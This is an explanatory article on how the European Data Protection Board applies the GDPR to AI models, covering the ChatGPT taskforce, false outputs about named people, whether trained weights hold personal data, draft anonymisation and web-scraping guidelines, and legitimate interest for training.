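# The European Data Protection Board and the enforcement of the GDPR on AI models and generative AI

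## What is the European Data Protection Board, and what did its ChatGPT taskforce do?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or the Board) is the EU body in which Europe's privacy regulators agree on how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its members are the national data protection authorities of the 27 EU countries and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply the GDPR, and their authorities take part in the Board's work without a vote. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Board set up a taskforce on it. The taskforce's May 2024 report was the Board's first published view of how the GDPR applies to a large language model, the kind of AI system that generates text.

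### What the GDPR regulates and who enforces it

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names, photographs and any detail that someone could link to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. "Processing" means almost anything an organisation can do with such data, including collecting, storing and deleting it. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it is responsible for that processing. A controller outside Europe, such as a company in San Francisco, is still bound by the GDPR if it offers its service to people in the EU.

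Every controller needs a legal basis from the list in Article 6, such as consent or a contract with the person. Legitimate interest, the basis that matters most for AI, allows processing without consent if the controller passes a three-step test. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, such as health, political opinion or sexual orientation, unless an exception also applies.

Besides having a legal basis, all processing must follow the principles in Article 5, which include fairness, transparency, accuracy and data minimisation (using no more data than the purpose needs), and the controller must be able to show that it complies. People have the right to ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected, object to some uses and, in many cases, have the data deleted. Breaches can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, as TechCrunch noted in its coverage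 of a ChatGPT complaint.

National authorities enforce the GDPR, and each can investigate, issue orders and impose fines on its own territory. A company that operates across Europe could therefore face some thirty parallel cases. To prevent this, the GDPR has a one-stop-shop, which makes the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment the lead authority for cross-border cases. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities concerned have four weeks to object. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the lead authority is often Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and every national authority can open its own case against it.

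### What the Board can do

The Board acts through the national authorities; it does not investigate companies itself and cannot fine them. Some of its powers are much stronger than others.

Guidelines, the Board's mildest instrument, set out how it interprets part of the law. They are not formally binding, but they contain the published views of the regulators who will judge a company's case. An opinion under Article 64(2) answers a specific question that is of general importance or affects more than one country. Any national authority can ask for one, as can the Board's chair or the European Commission. France's authority asked for one on facial recognition for air passengers. The EDPB's *Facial recognition at airports* summarises the answer: of four ways to store travellers' face data, only those that left the data or the encryption key with the traveller could comply. No airport received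 an order as a result. But if a national authority departs from such an opinion, another authority can take the matter back to the Board for a binding decision.

This Article 65 procedure also settles disputes between a lead authority and other authorities that object to its draft decision. The EDPB (2023) described one such case on 13 April 2023. Several authorities had objected to an Irish draft decision on Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States, and the Board had to settle whether the final decision must include a fine or an additional order to bring the processing into line with the law. The Irish authority then had one month to adopt a final decision on that basis. It issued the decision to Meta, which included a fine of €1.2 billion.

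Under Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. It can then ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, due within two weeks. Norway's authority used this procedure against Meta's targeted advertising in 2023.

A taskforce is a working group where officials from the national authorities exchange information and views. Its conclusions do not bind the companies or the authorities.

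### The ChatGPT taskforce

At the same meeting as the Meta decision, the Board's members set up the taskforce to cooperate and exchange information on possible enforcement. Two weeks earlier, Italy's authority had ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT in Italy, and the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023) list the Italian update on ChatGPT under "any other business". Spain's authority said on the day of the meeting that it was opening its own preliminary investigation, according to Gizmodo's *European Data Protection Board Launches ChatGPT Task Force*.

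At the time, OpenAI had no office in the EU, so the one-stop-shop did not apply. Italy could act without Ireland's agreement, and Spain did not have to reach the same conclusions as Italy. The taskforce was an improvised substitute that could encourage the authorities to take a common approach but could not require one.

The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) sets out the more precise mandate that the Board gave the group on 16 January 2024. The group was to exchange information about the authorities' dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work, help coordinate what they told the public, and quickly identify the issues that needed a common approach. On 15 February OpenAI established an Irish company, and Ireland's authority became its lead authority for cross-border cases. Several older national investigations stayed open, according to *AI, ChatGPT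 and the EDPB* by the Irish law firm William Fry. The taskforce's report covers the period before this change, from November 2022 to February 2024.

The taskforce's short report, dated 23 May 2024, is most useful for dividing ChatGPT's data processing into five stages rather than treating it as one act: collecting training data, pre-processing it (such as by filtering), training the model, handling users' prompts and producing answers, and training again on those prompts. Each stage needs its own legal justification. Someone whose old forum post ends up in a training set has no dealings with OpenAI, while someone typing into the chat window does, and the company has different legal obligations in each case.

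On lawfulness, the taskforce began with web scraping, the automated collection of information from publicly available pages. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, and the taskforce did not rule on whether that claim succeeded. It described safeguards that could tip the balance in a company's favour, in a passage quoted in 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024). A developer could define precise collection criteria, exclude certain kinds of data or certain sources, such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data before training. OpenAI must prove that such measures work.

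The taskforce was stricter about special categories of data. One exception in Article 9 covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but data does not qualify just because it is on an open web page. The law firm Philip Lee explains in its note on the report that the person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public. The taskforce acknowledged that nobody could check this item by item across a scraped dataset, and suggested filtering instead.

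The taskforce said fairness requires that a company not shift its own legal risk onto the people whose data it handles. OpenAI therefore cannot merely state in its terms of use that users are responsible for what they type, because people will sooner or later enter personal data into a public chatbot. If a user pastes in a neighbour's medical history and the model later repeats it to a stranger, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that its terms prohibited entering such data.

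Transparency duties depend on the stage of processing. The GDPR normally requires a controller that obtains data indirectly to inform the people concerned, but Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty to inform each person where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The taskforce accepted that this exemption might apply to web scraping. No such exemption covers prompts, which OpenAI collects directly from users, so it must tell them clearly that it may train on what they write.

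On individuals' rights, the taskforce noted that OpenAI encouraged people to request erasure when correction was not technically feasible. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* says this means a person might be able to stop ChatGPT from generating a false statement about them, but not have it corrected. The taskforce wanted OpenAI to keep improving how people can exercise their rights. It also stated a general rule that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", which The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* described as potentially far-reaching. The report does not fully explain how developers could follow this rule, given that they cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model.

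### What the report left open

The taskforce did not decide whether OpenAI's scraping had been lawful. Global Relay wrote that there were "still more questions than answers", and readers drew opposite conclusions from the report. Verdict reported that OpenAI's scraping still did not comply with EU rules, although the taskforce had made no such finding. The barristers at 5 Essex Chambers thought the Board was creating a way for AI companies to operate within the GDPR. Philip Lee found the report "more accepting than many were expecting".

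The Board explained that the national investigations were still running. It called the contents "preliminary views" that did not prejudge what any authority would decide, and Reuters reported that the taskforce described them as a "common denominator" among the authorities. This is a sound reason for not declaring OpenAI guilty or innocent. Only a national authority can make that finding, after hearing the company, and a working group that announced the result beforehand would have given OpenAI a ground for appeal.

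The open cases are a weaker reason for saying so little about the general question. Whether anyone may scrape the open web for training data, and on what conditions, does not depend on the facts of one company's case. The reason was also somewhat circular, since Global Relay cites reports that several national authorities were waiting for the taskforce's recommendations before moving on their own cases. The taskforce did produce a five-page common questionnaire for immediate use, covering legal basis, retention, security and rights, which several authorities had already sent to OpenAI. At the same May meeting, the Board also decided to write guidelines on generative AI, beginning with scraping, but the draft took until July 2026.

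### False statements and the accuracy principle

The taskforce came closest to a firm ruling on accuracy. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate with regard to the purpose of the processing, and the controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. Language models are poorly suited to this rule because they build text from likely continuations, so they can generate a fluent biography of a real person that matches no source, which is usually called hallucination. A false statement about a named person is still information relating to that person, so being false does not exempt it from the GDPR.

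OpenAI could use the wording about purpose in its defence. If it processes data to train a model that writes plausible text, a wrong birth date arguably doesn't defeat that purpose. The taskforce partly accepted this argument. According to William Fry, it distinguished input from output and acknowledged that the aim of the processing was to train the model, not to supply accurate facts. But people use ChatGPT to answer questions, and the taskforce observed that they were likely to take the answers as factually accurate, including answers about individuals.

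OpenAI must tell users how the system produces its output and warn them that the text, "although syntactically correct, may be biased or made up". Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the taskforce as saying that such measures help to prevent misinterpretation but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

The taskforce did not say what would be sufficient. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), a legal study of what people can do about false AI output, describes the remedies hinted at so far as "rather more timid" than the ones some complainants want. At the other extreme, it cites Alexander Hanff, a privacy specialist who asked for the GPT models to be deleted completely because he argued that filters and blocks do not fulfil the rights to erasure or rectification. The criticism is a little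 hard on the taskforce, which had called disclaimers inadequate, but it is fair about the taskforce's failure to specify an adequate remedy.

Two complaints from noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, soon tested that gap. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The second, far more serious, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen of Trondheim, Norway, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with Norway's authority on 20 March 2025, rests on the accuracy principle. It names OpenAI's American company as the respondent instead of the Irish one, which matters for the one-stop-shop because a case against the Irish company would ordinarily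 belong to Dublin.

noyb's lawyers took the same line on disclaimers as the taskforce, and then went further. In noyb's *AI hallucinations*, Kleanthi Sardeli argues that a company cannot merely hide false information from users while it goes on processing that information internally. By then OpenAI had updated ChatGPT so that it searched the internet when users asked about people. That makes a repeat of the Holmen answer less likely. It does not settle whether the old falsehood is still somewhere in the model.

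The Board returned to accuracy in July 2026, in paragraphs 39 to 42 of its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October. It warns that developers who scrape from mixed or unreliable sources will find it difficult or impossible to ensure accuracy, and that stored data goes out of date. Collecting less data makes it easier to track. The Board says developers should, "to the greatest extent possible", prefer official and well-maintained sources, record when they scraped each item, and validate the data before training by checking formats and spot-checking random samples for factual errors.

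This is sensible advice about inputs, and it would catch the outdated job title or the wrong phone number. It would have done very little for Holmen, because the model made up the claim that he was a murderer; it did not come from an unreliable website. Under paragraph 40, developers should also consider the final result of training to minimise the risk of incorrect output, and a model they expect to produce personal data should comply with the accuracy principle. But the three recommended measures all concern the scraped data, and the paragraph gives no method for making output accurate. National authorities have suggested methods. Sweden's, for instance, pointed in 2025 to systems that retrieve documents before answering, confidence thresholds and human review.

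Companies mostly rely on filters that block known false answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the Board's acceptance of output filtering as a concession to the technology, because deleting a false answer corrects nothing if the model generates it again at the next prompt. It remains open whether a filter can satisfy the accuracy principle or whether the model must be changed. Sardeli's objection to filters depends on the claim that the model holds personal data about Holmen even when nobody is prompting it, which OpenAI's critics tend to take for granted.

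## When does an AI model count as personal data, and what follows if it was trained unlawfully?

On 4 September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the Board for an opinion on four questions. The first was whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data when nobody is prompting it. The second and third were how a developer can show that legitimate interest justifies the training, and how a company can show the same for running the finished model. The fourth was what unlawful training means for later use of the model. Ireland pointed out that the national authorities had no common position. The Board replied on 17 December with its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

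The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if a model is anonymous, nobody can demand that a company erase their data from it, and the company needs no legal basis to store the model.

### How weights can hold personal data

A language model is a file of numbers called weights, often billions of them, and it contains no table of records about people. Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the text in its training set, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

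Suppose a ten-digit phone number appears on many scraped pages next to its owner's name, and each digit is one token. A model that has learned nothing about the number gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so it produces the full number about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model produces the number about one time in three. Anyone who types the name then has a good chance of getting the number, even though no single weight contains it. The Board describes this by saying that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters.

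### The Board's test for anonymity

Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to output personal data. The Opinion's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, and a model designed to answer questions about particular people using data from its training set.

For every other model trained on personal data, an authority must consider the risk that someone extracts personal data directly from the model and the risk that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both risks must be insignificant for every person whose data was used in the training. The Board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and any other information that could help.

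A company that claims its model is anonymous has to supply the evidence. It can show that it chose its sources carefully, filtered out personal data it did not need, and used training methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can change the model. Output filters also count, but only as protection against queries that draw out personal data, because someone with direct access to the weights can bypass them. The Board also expects records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results, including attempts to make it repeat its training data and to work out whether a given person's data was in the training set. Passing these tests proves resistance only to the attacks they covered. If the authority cannot confirm from the records that the measures worked, it can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, even if it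 has not extracted anyone's data from the model.

Paragraph 46 of the Opinion adds that whether a model counts as personal data may depend on who can access it. For example, an insurer might train a model on old claims letters to help 300 employees draft replies. The model runs on the insurer's servers, which log every query, and employees see only the text it generates. The data protection authority would want to know what personal data a curious or dishonest employee could extract, and what would happen if the model file leaked. Because access is restricted, the authority might accept fairly limited testing.

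Now the insurer publishes the weights. The model has not changed, but an unknown number of people can query it without limit, remove its filters and try attacks that the insurer has never heard of. The old test results no longer cover these conditions. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a company can tighten or shut down a query service when a better attack appears, but it cannot recall published weights.

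### How much do models memorise?

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) measured what models have learned about individuals. Staufer selected 200 people from Wikidata, the open database related to Wikipedia, half with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. Staufer then tested 15 openly available models on five facts about each person: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. The test phrased each fact in eleven ways and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the true value than to 100 false ones, after correcting for hints in the person's name.

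Under a strict standard that required the true value to win in every phrasing, Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. When one successful phrasing was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. Larger models did not always memorise more, as the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA scored 18.7% on the lesser-known group, below the 8B model's 22.4%.

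These averages matter less to the Board's test than the number of people affected, because one extractable person is enough to defeat a claim of anonymity. In LLaMA 3.1-8B, only 3 of the 100 lesser-known people had no memorised facts. This weakens the case for calling such a model anonymous but doesn't disprove it, because everyone in the study has a public Wikidata entry, and ranking the right birthplace above 100 wrong ones is easier than producing it unprompted. Staufer suggests that the lenient count may be the legally relevant one, since the legal test is what someone can foreseeably retrieve. But an attacker who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of the eleven phrasings produced it.

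A model can also correctly predict text that was not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the public training data of the model OLMo 2 32B with similar passages written later. The model completed the last ten tokens of the later passages about 24% as often as those of the training passages, so roughly a quarter of what looked like memorisation was ordinary predictability.

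They also found the opposite problem. In tests of Llama 3.1 70B on books, a 50-token passage could count as memorised even if the model would almost never generate it. For example, a passage with a probability of one in 10<sup>20</sup> is above the thresholds they calculated, but someone sampling a billion times a second would need about three thousand years, on average, to see it once. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries. This fits the Board's test well, since memorisation makes a model personal data only if somebody has a realistic way of getting the information out.

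### Hamburg's view that language models store no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection authority published five months before the Opinion, takes the opposite position. A model breaks the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record only that "ller" is a likely continuation of "Mü" in some contexts. Hamburg argues that word fragments and the statistical relationships between them don't point to a particular person or their property, unlike the identifiers in the Court of Justice's earlier cases, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers.

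Hamburg also argues that attacks on language models may take too much effort to count as a means of identification. Under the Court's case law, a means does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The attacks need expertise, and an attacker must compare the output with the training data to know whether it is memorised or invented. One team of researchers spent only $200 on 25 million queries, but Hamburg notes that they also had to check the results against nine terabytes of data.

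If Hamburg's authority is right, people can demand access, correction or erasure for what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not for the model itself. Denmark's authority had already compared a model to a statistical report in 2023. Baden-Württemberg's authority, also in Germany, leaned the other way in October 2024. It noted that someone may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

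The Board answered that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. On tokens, this is plainly the better view. An ordinary text file also stores a name as a series of numbers, each standing for a letter that occurs in thousands of other names, yet it can contain personal data. Hamburg correctly points out that no key can restore a model's whole training set the way a key restores an encrypted file, but this makes no difference to a person whose phone number the model outputs.

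The argument about effort is much better, and the Board accepts the legal standard behind it. The remaining dispute is about facts, which differ from model to model and change as attacks improve. A single model that readily outputs personal data is enough to disprove a rule that no language model ever stores any. The Board's case-by-case test allows for such models, although it gives developers far less certainty.

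### One dataset, two legal answers

The Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* then changed how the test works. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers instead of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

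On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a personal opinion always relates to the person who holds it, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). It also ruled that coded data is not personal data for everyone in all cases. The comments in dispute could therefore be personal data for the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which collected them, but anonymous for Deloitte, which received them in coded form, provided Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the people who wrote them. However, the SRB's duty to inform those people arose when it collected their comments, so only the SRB's own ability to identify them mattered for that duty. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

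The Board had joined the case on the Supervisor's side and lost on the most important point. The judgment, as published on the legal research site Lexploria, records the Board's warning that controllers could take data out of the law's reach by sending it to someone without the key, even if the recipient's use of it put people at significant risk. The digital rights network EDRi says in *When data relate to us* that the ruling makes identifiability depend on what anyone could reasonably do with the data, and contrasts this with the European Commission's proposal to tie the definition of personal data to a controller's own ability to identify people. EDRi's reading of the ruling is hard to reconcile with what the Court said about Deloitte.

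### The draft guidelines of July 2026

The Board incorporated the ruling into its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a consultation draft adopted on 7 July 2026 to replace guidance from 2014. Under the draft, a company must identify the holders for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous and assess its anonymity from each holder's position.

The draft offers two ways to do this. Under the contextual approach, the company works out what each relevant holder could realistically do. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences between holders and assumes that any feasible method is available to somebody. The simplified approach is easier and safer, but the company may end up treating data as personal when it legally isn't.

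Either way, the company applies the same three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of attributes belonging to one person. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, the only suited dog-walker fails this test.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a record with other data about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about an individual that they could not have learned from general knowledge or from the population at large.

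Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, but data that fails one needs further analysis, because it may still be impossible for anyone to identify a person from it.

The draft covers AI models only briefly. It treats them as a kind of aggregated data, where the danger is that someone could infer information about a person by prompting the model. Its most useful addition is a comparison between two versions of the data, one produced with a person's records and one without them. If the inference works equally well from both, it comes from general patterns and not from that person's data.

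This could matter to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer. Under the draft, if a model trained without any pages about Holmen would produce the same story, the story is not evidence that the model itself relates to him. That would greatly weaken noyb's argument that a filter leaves the falsehood inside the model. The Opinion seems broader, because it includes inaccurate, statistically inferred personal data in what someone might extract from a model.

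The draft also allows a model to be anonymous for one holder and personal data for another, whereas the test in the Opinion covers what the controller "or another person" could do to identify people. Two rules limit this. A contractor that processes data on a company's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from the company's position, so the insurer cannot make its model anonymous by hosting it with a cloud provider. If a holder is likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify people from it, the data is personal for the holder as well.

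The draft also slightly supports Hamburg's position. In one of its examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell which of the many results is correct. The Board says this does not violate the No Inference criterion, which is close to Hamburg's point about distinguishing memorised data from invented output. But the Board also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster, so an argument based on the effort an attack takes will probably get weaker every year.

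### Is the framework too burdensome?

A developer could reasonably object that these requirements are too demanding. The risk must be insignificant for every person in a training set that may cover millions. Comparing a large language model trained with and without someone's data could require a second training run for each person. The contextual approach may require a company to consider rogue employees, investigative journalists and foreign intelligence agencies, and the Board admits that this approach "can be quite complex".

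Brännvall and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE object instead that the draft requires documentation of testing but does not explain what makes a test good enough. If a test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, checking 1,000 people's records will produce about one false alarm even when the model leaks nothing, so two or three real exposures could easily go unnoticed. They want developers to validate tests on cases where the leakage is known, and to report what each test could have missed. They also point out that the draft does not make clear whether a model's "data" means its weights or its answers.

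The complaint that testing for anonymity is burdensome is strongest for small models. Brännvall and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to share a formula with a handful of coefficients, calculated from several thousand patients. A full programme of simulated attacks seems excessive for such a formula, and Finland's health data authority, Findata, starts with a questionnaire about how the applicant built the model. The complaint is weaker for large language models, because a company can accept that the GDPR applies and comply with it instead of claiming anonymity. It would then have to answer erasure requests for a model from which it cannot easily remove anyone's data, which is why developers want the exemption.

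### When the training was unlawful

An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the affected part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is impossible, the authority may, under the EDPB's Opinion, order deletion of the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and the authority can weigh the gravity of the breach, the risks to people, the amount of data, the cost and whether retraining would fix the problem. It can order erasure even if nobody has requested it. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

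The effect of unlawful training on later use of the model depends on whether it still holds personal data and who runs it. The Opinion covers three scenarios.

In scenario 1, the model still holds personal data and the developer deploys it. The unlawful training does not automatically make the deployment unlawful. But an order to delete the data would also stop its later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for the deployment, the unlawful training counts against the developer.

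In scenario 2, another company deploys the model. Hamburg would hold only the developer responsible for the training, but the Board expects the deploying company to check the model's origin. A bank that licenses a chatbot model, for example, should ask where the training data came from, whether any of it was leaked in a data breach, and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. The greater the risk to people, the more thorough the check must be. A developer's declaration of conformity under the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, is relevant but not conclusive. The duty is sensible, but the bank may struggle to verify the developer's answers, since developers rarely publish their full training data.

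In scenario 3, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. If the company can demonstrate that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training does not affect that operation. Any personal data that users later type into the model is assessed separately.

A developer could seemingly profit from breaking the law by scraping personal data, training a model on it, then anonymising the model and selling it. The Board responds that the developer remains liable for the training, and that merely asserting anonymity is not enough. There is also a principled case for not applying data protection law to the anonymised model, since that law controls the use of information about people and a truly anonymous model contains none.

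That defence explains why the bank may use the model, but not why the developer should keep the proceeds. A fine tied to turnover may be small next to the value of a successful model, so the power to order deletion would be the main deterrent. The Opinion says authorities can still take corrective measures against the original training in scenario 3, and it lists erasing the model among such measures. But it also says the breach should not affect the model's later operation, and it does not explain how an authority could delete an anonymous model without affecting its operation.

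For now, this loophole is narrow because it is hard to prove that a large language model is anonymous. The draft guidelines could widen it. If anonymity depends on who holds the model, a company with only restricted access could argue that the model is anonymous in its hands, even though the developer can still extract personal data from it. The company would then claim the benefit of scenario 3, although the model falls under scenario 2 for the developer.

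## May companies train AI on people's data without their consent?

The Board says companies may train AI on people's data without their consent if they can show that a legitimate interest justifies the training. The GDPR does not rank its legal bases, so a company without consent is not automatically in a weaker position than one with it.

Consent is rarely practical for scraped data. A developer that copies millions of web pages has no relationship with the people who appear on them, often cannot tell who they are, and would have to contact each of them before collecting anything. People can also withdraw consent at any time, which is a problem when the developer cannot easily remove their data from a trained model.

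In its draft Guidelines 03/2026, the EDPB says that people do not consent to scraping for AI training by putting personal information on an open web page. A developer also cannot infer consent from the absence of a robots.txt file, which website owners use to ask automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages. The other legal bases, such as a contract with the person, will generally not fit either, which leaves legitimate interest.

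### A lawful interest and a need for the data

A company must pass all three steps of the test in paragraphs 66 to 108 of the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. The first step requires an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Detecting fraud and developing a chatbot to assist users can both qualify. An interest does not qualify if it breaks another law, such as the AI Act's ban on certain manipulative systems.

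Developers of general-purpose models may not know what customers will do with them, which makes it harder to be precise. The draft guidelines recommend that they instead describe their objective, for example whether it is commercial or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or external use. "We are building a commercial language model to sell to other companies" would probably be enough, which means few developers will fail at this step.

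The second step is necessity, which means that the processing must serve the stated interest and that no less intrusive method could achieve it. If a developer could reach the same goal with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary. The Board says in the draft that limiting the amount of data collected, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, "may be crucial", and it suggests pseudonymised data (with names replaced by codes) or synthetic data as possible alternatives.

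Much depends on how good the alternative has to be. Suppose a developer could train on licensed books and carefully filtered web pages, but the resulting model would be slightly worse. In the main text of the Opinion, the Board asks whether the alternative would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". Under that wording, the developer can keep scraping. A footnote quotes a much stricter standard from Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court of Justice in a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents. He wrote of the alternative that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately", even if it is not the most effective option. The developer would probably fail that test. The draft guidelines use "equally effective", which favours developers, since they can usually argue that more data makes a better model.

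### The balancing test

The third step weighs the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. These people have an interest in controlling what happens to their data, and mass collection may make them feel watched and censor themselves. In the draft, the Board adds that a model connected to a web search tool might be able to identify people who meant to write anonymously.

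Benefits count as well, including better access to healthcare or education. But the EDPB tells authorities to consider the people in the training data separately from the people whose data the finished model processes. Someone whose old blog posts helped train a chatbot may get none of the benefit that another person gets from using it to write a job application.

The potential harm depends on the kind of data, the scale of the collection and who the people are. Location data, financial data and data about children weigh heavily. Authorities should also ask how likely the harm is once the company's safeguards are in place.

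They must then consider what people could reasonably expect. A line about AI training in a privacy policy is not enough to show that people expected it. The Board cites the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The Court accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could outweigh users' rights, because the processing was extensive and users could not reasonably expect it.

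The EDPB's draft gives one clear example where people can reasonably expect AI developers to take their data and one where they cannot. In the first, they upload it to a freely accessible platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. In the second, the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to let only humans through) and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data.

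Most websites fall somewhere between these two platforms. A forum from 2008 probably has no policy on AI. Both examples also concern people who upload their own data. If a man writes about his ex-wife's debts on his blog, the blog's settings are no evidence of what she expects. The Board says people are more likely to expect reuse of what they published themselves, but it does not say how much it should count against a developer that someone else published the data.

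### Which safeguards count

If people's interests seem to outweigh the company's, the company can try to restore the balance with mitigating measures. Under both the Opinion and the draft, measures that the GDPR already requires do not count. Otherwise a company could get credit twice for ordinary compliance by presenting it as a concession.

Article 21 already lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest, but they must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. Honouring that right does not count in a company's favour, but offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins does, because it goes further than the law requires. The Opinion also suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, deleting data when the law would not require it, and replacing real names and email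 addresses with fake ones.

The draft guidelines repeat the rule but then make it unclear. Their list of mitigating measures includes deleting unnecessary personal data as soon as possible, which the data minimisation principle already requires of everyone. A developer reading the list cannot tell which measures will count in its favour, so the Board should clarify this in the final version.

The more important change is in the Board's treatment of robots.txt. The Opinion treats respecting such a file as a possible extra safeguard, at least where the necessity test does not already require it, so a developer that ignored the file could try to compensate with other measures. The draft lists the exclusion of websites that "clearly oppose the scraping of their content" under data minimisation. If that principle requires the exclusion, respecting the file does not count as an extra safeguard,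 and ignoring it may be a breach in itself, whatever other safeguards the developer has.

Stricter treatment of robots.txt may be a good idea, but it doesn't fit well under data minimisation. That principle is about whether the developer needs the data, while a robots.txt file shows only that the site's operator doesn't want crawlers. A newspaper might block crawlers because it hopes to sell licences, and its articles might be exactly what the developer needs. The file is better evidence of what users expect, and the draft also mentions it when discussing those expectations.

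As an example of how the whole test might come out, a company cannot rely on legitimate interest if it collects voice recordings from the internet to build and sell a voice generator and takes no extra measures to protect the training data or limit malicious reuse.

The company in the other example builds a text model using only freely accessible sources where the people concerned have manifestly made the content public. It leaves out copyrighted works whose rights holders have objected to text and data mining. It also limits memorisation, restricts problematic output, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in a public privacy policy. The Board says that in such a case the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

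That is the closest the draft comes to a safe harbour, but it is a narrow one. A news report about a trial or a restaurant review that names the waiter contains personal data that the person named did not publish. Any general crawl of the web picks up huge numbers of such pages. The draft gives no example of a developer who scrapes them and takes good precautions, which is the case most companies would want to know about.

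### Telling people about the scraping

The ChatGPT taskforce had accepted that scrapers might be exempt from informing each person if that would take disproportionate effort, and the draft explains how to apply this exemption. The company weighs the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not being told. It does this for the dataset as a whole, considering the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place.

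In one example, a developer collects posts going back 20 years from social media and discussion forums. The posts contain no direct identifiers and may concern millions of people, so the developer need only publish a notice and adopt safeguards such as excluding pages that directly identify people. In the other, a company fine-tunes a language model on two years of discussions among the 5,000 members of a closed group. The company has the members' full names and email addresses, so it must inform each of them.

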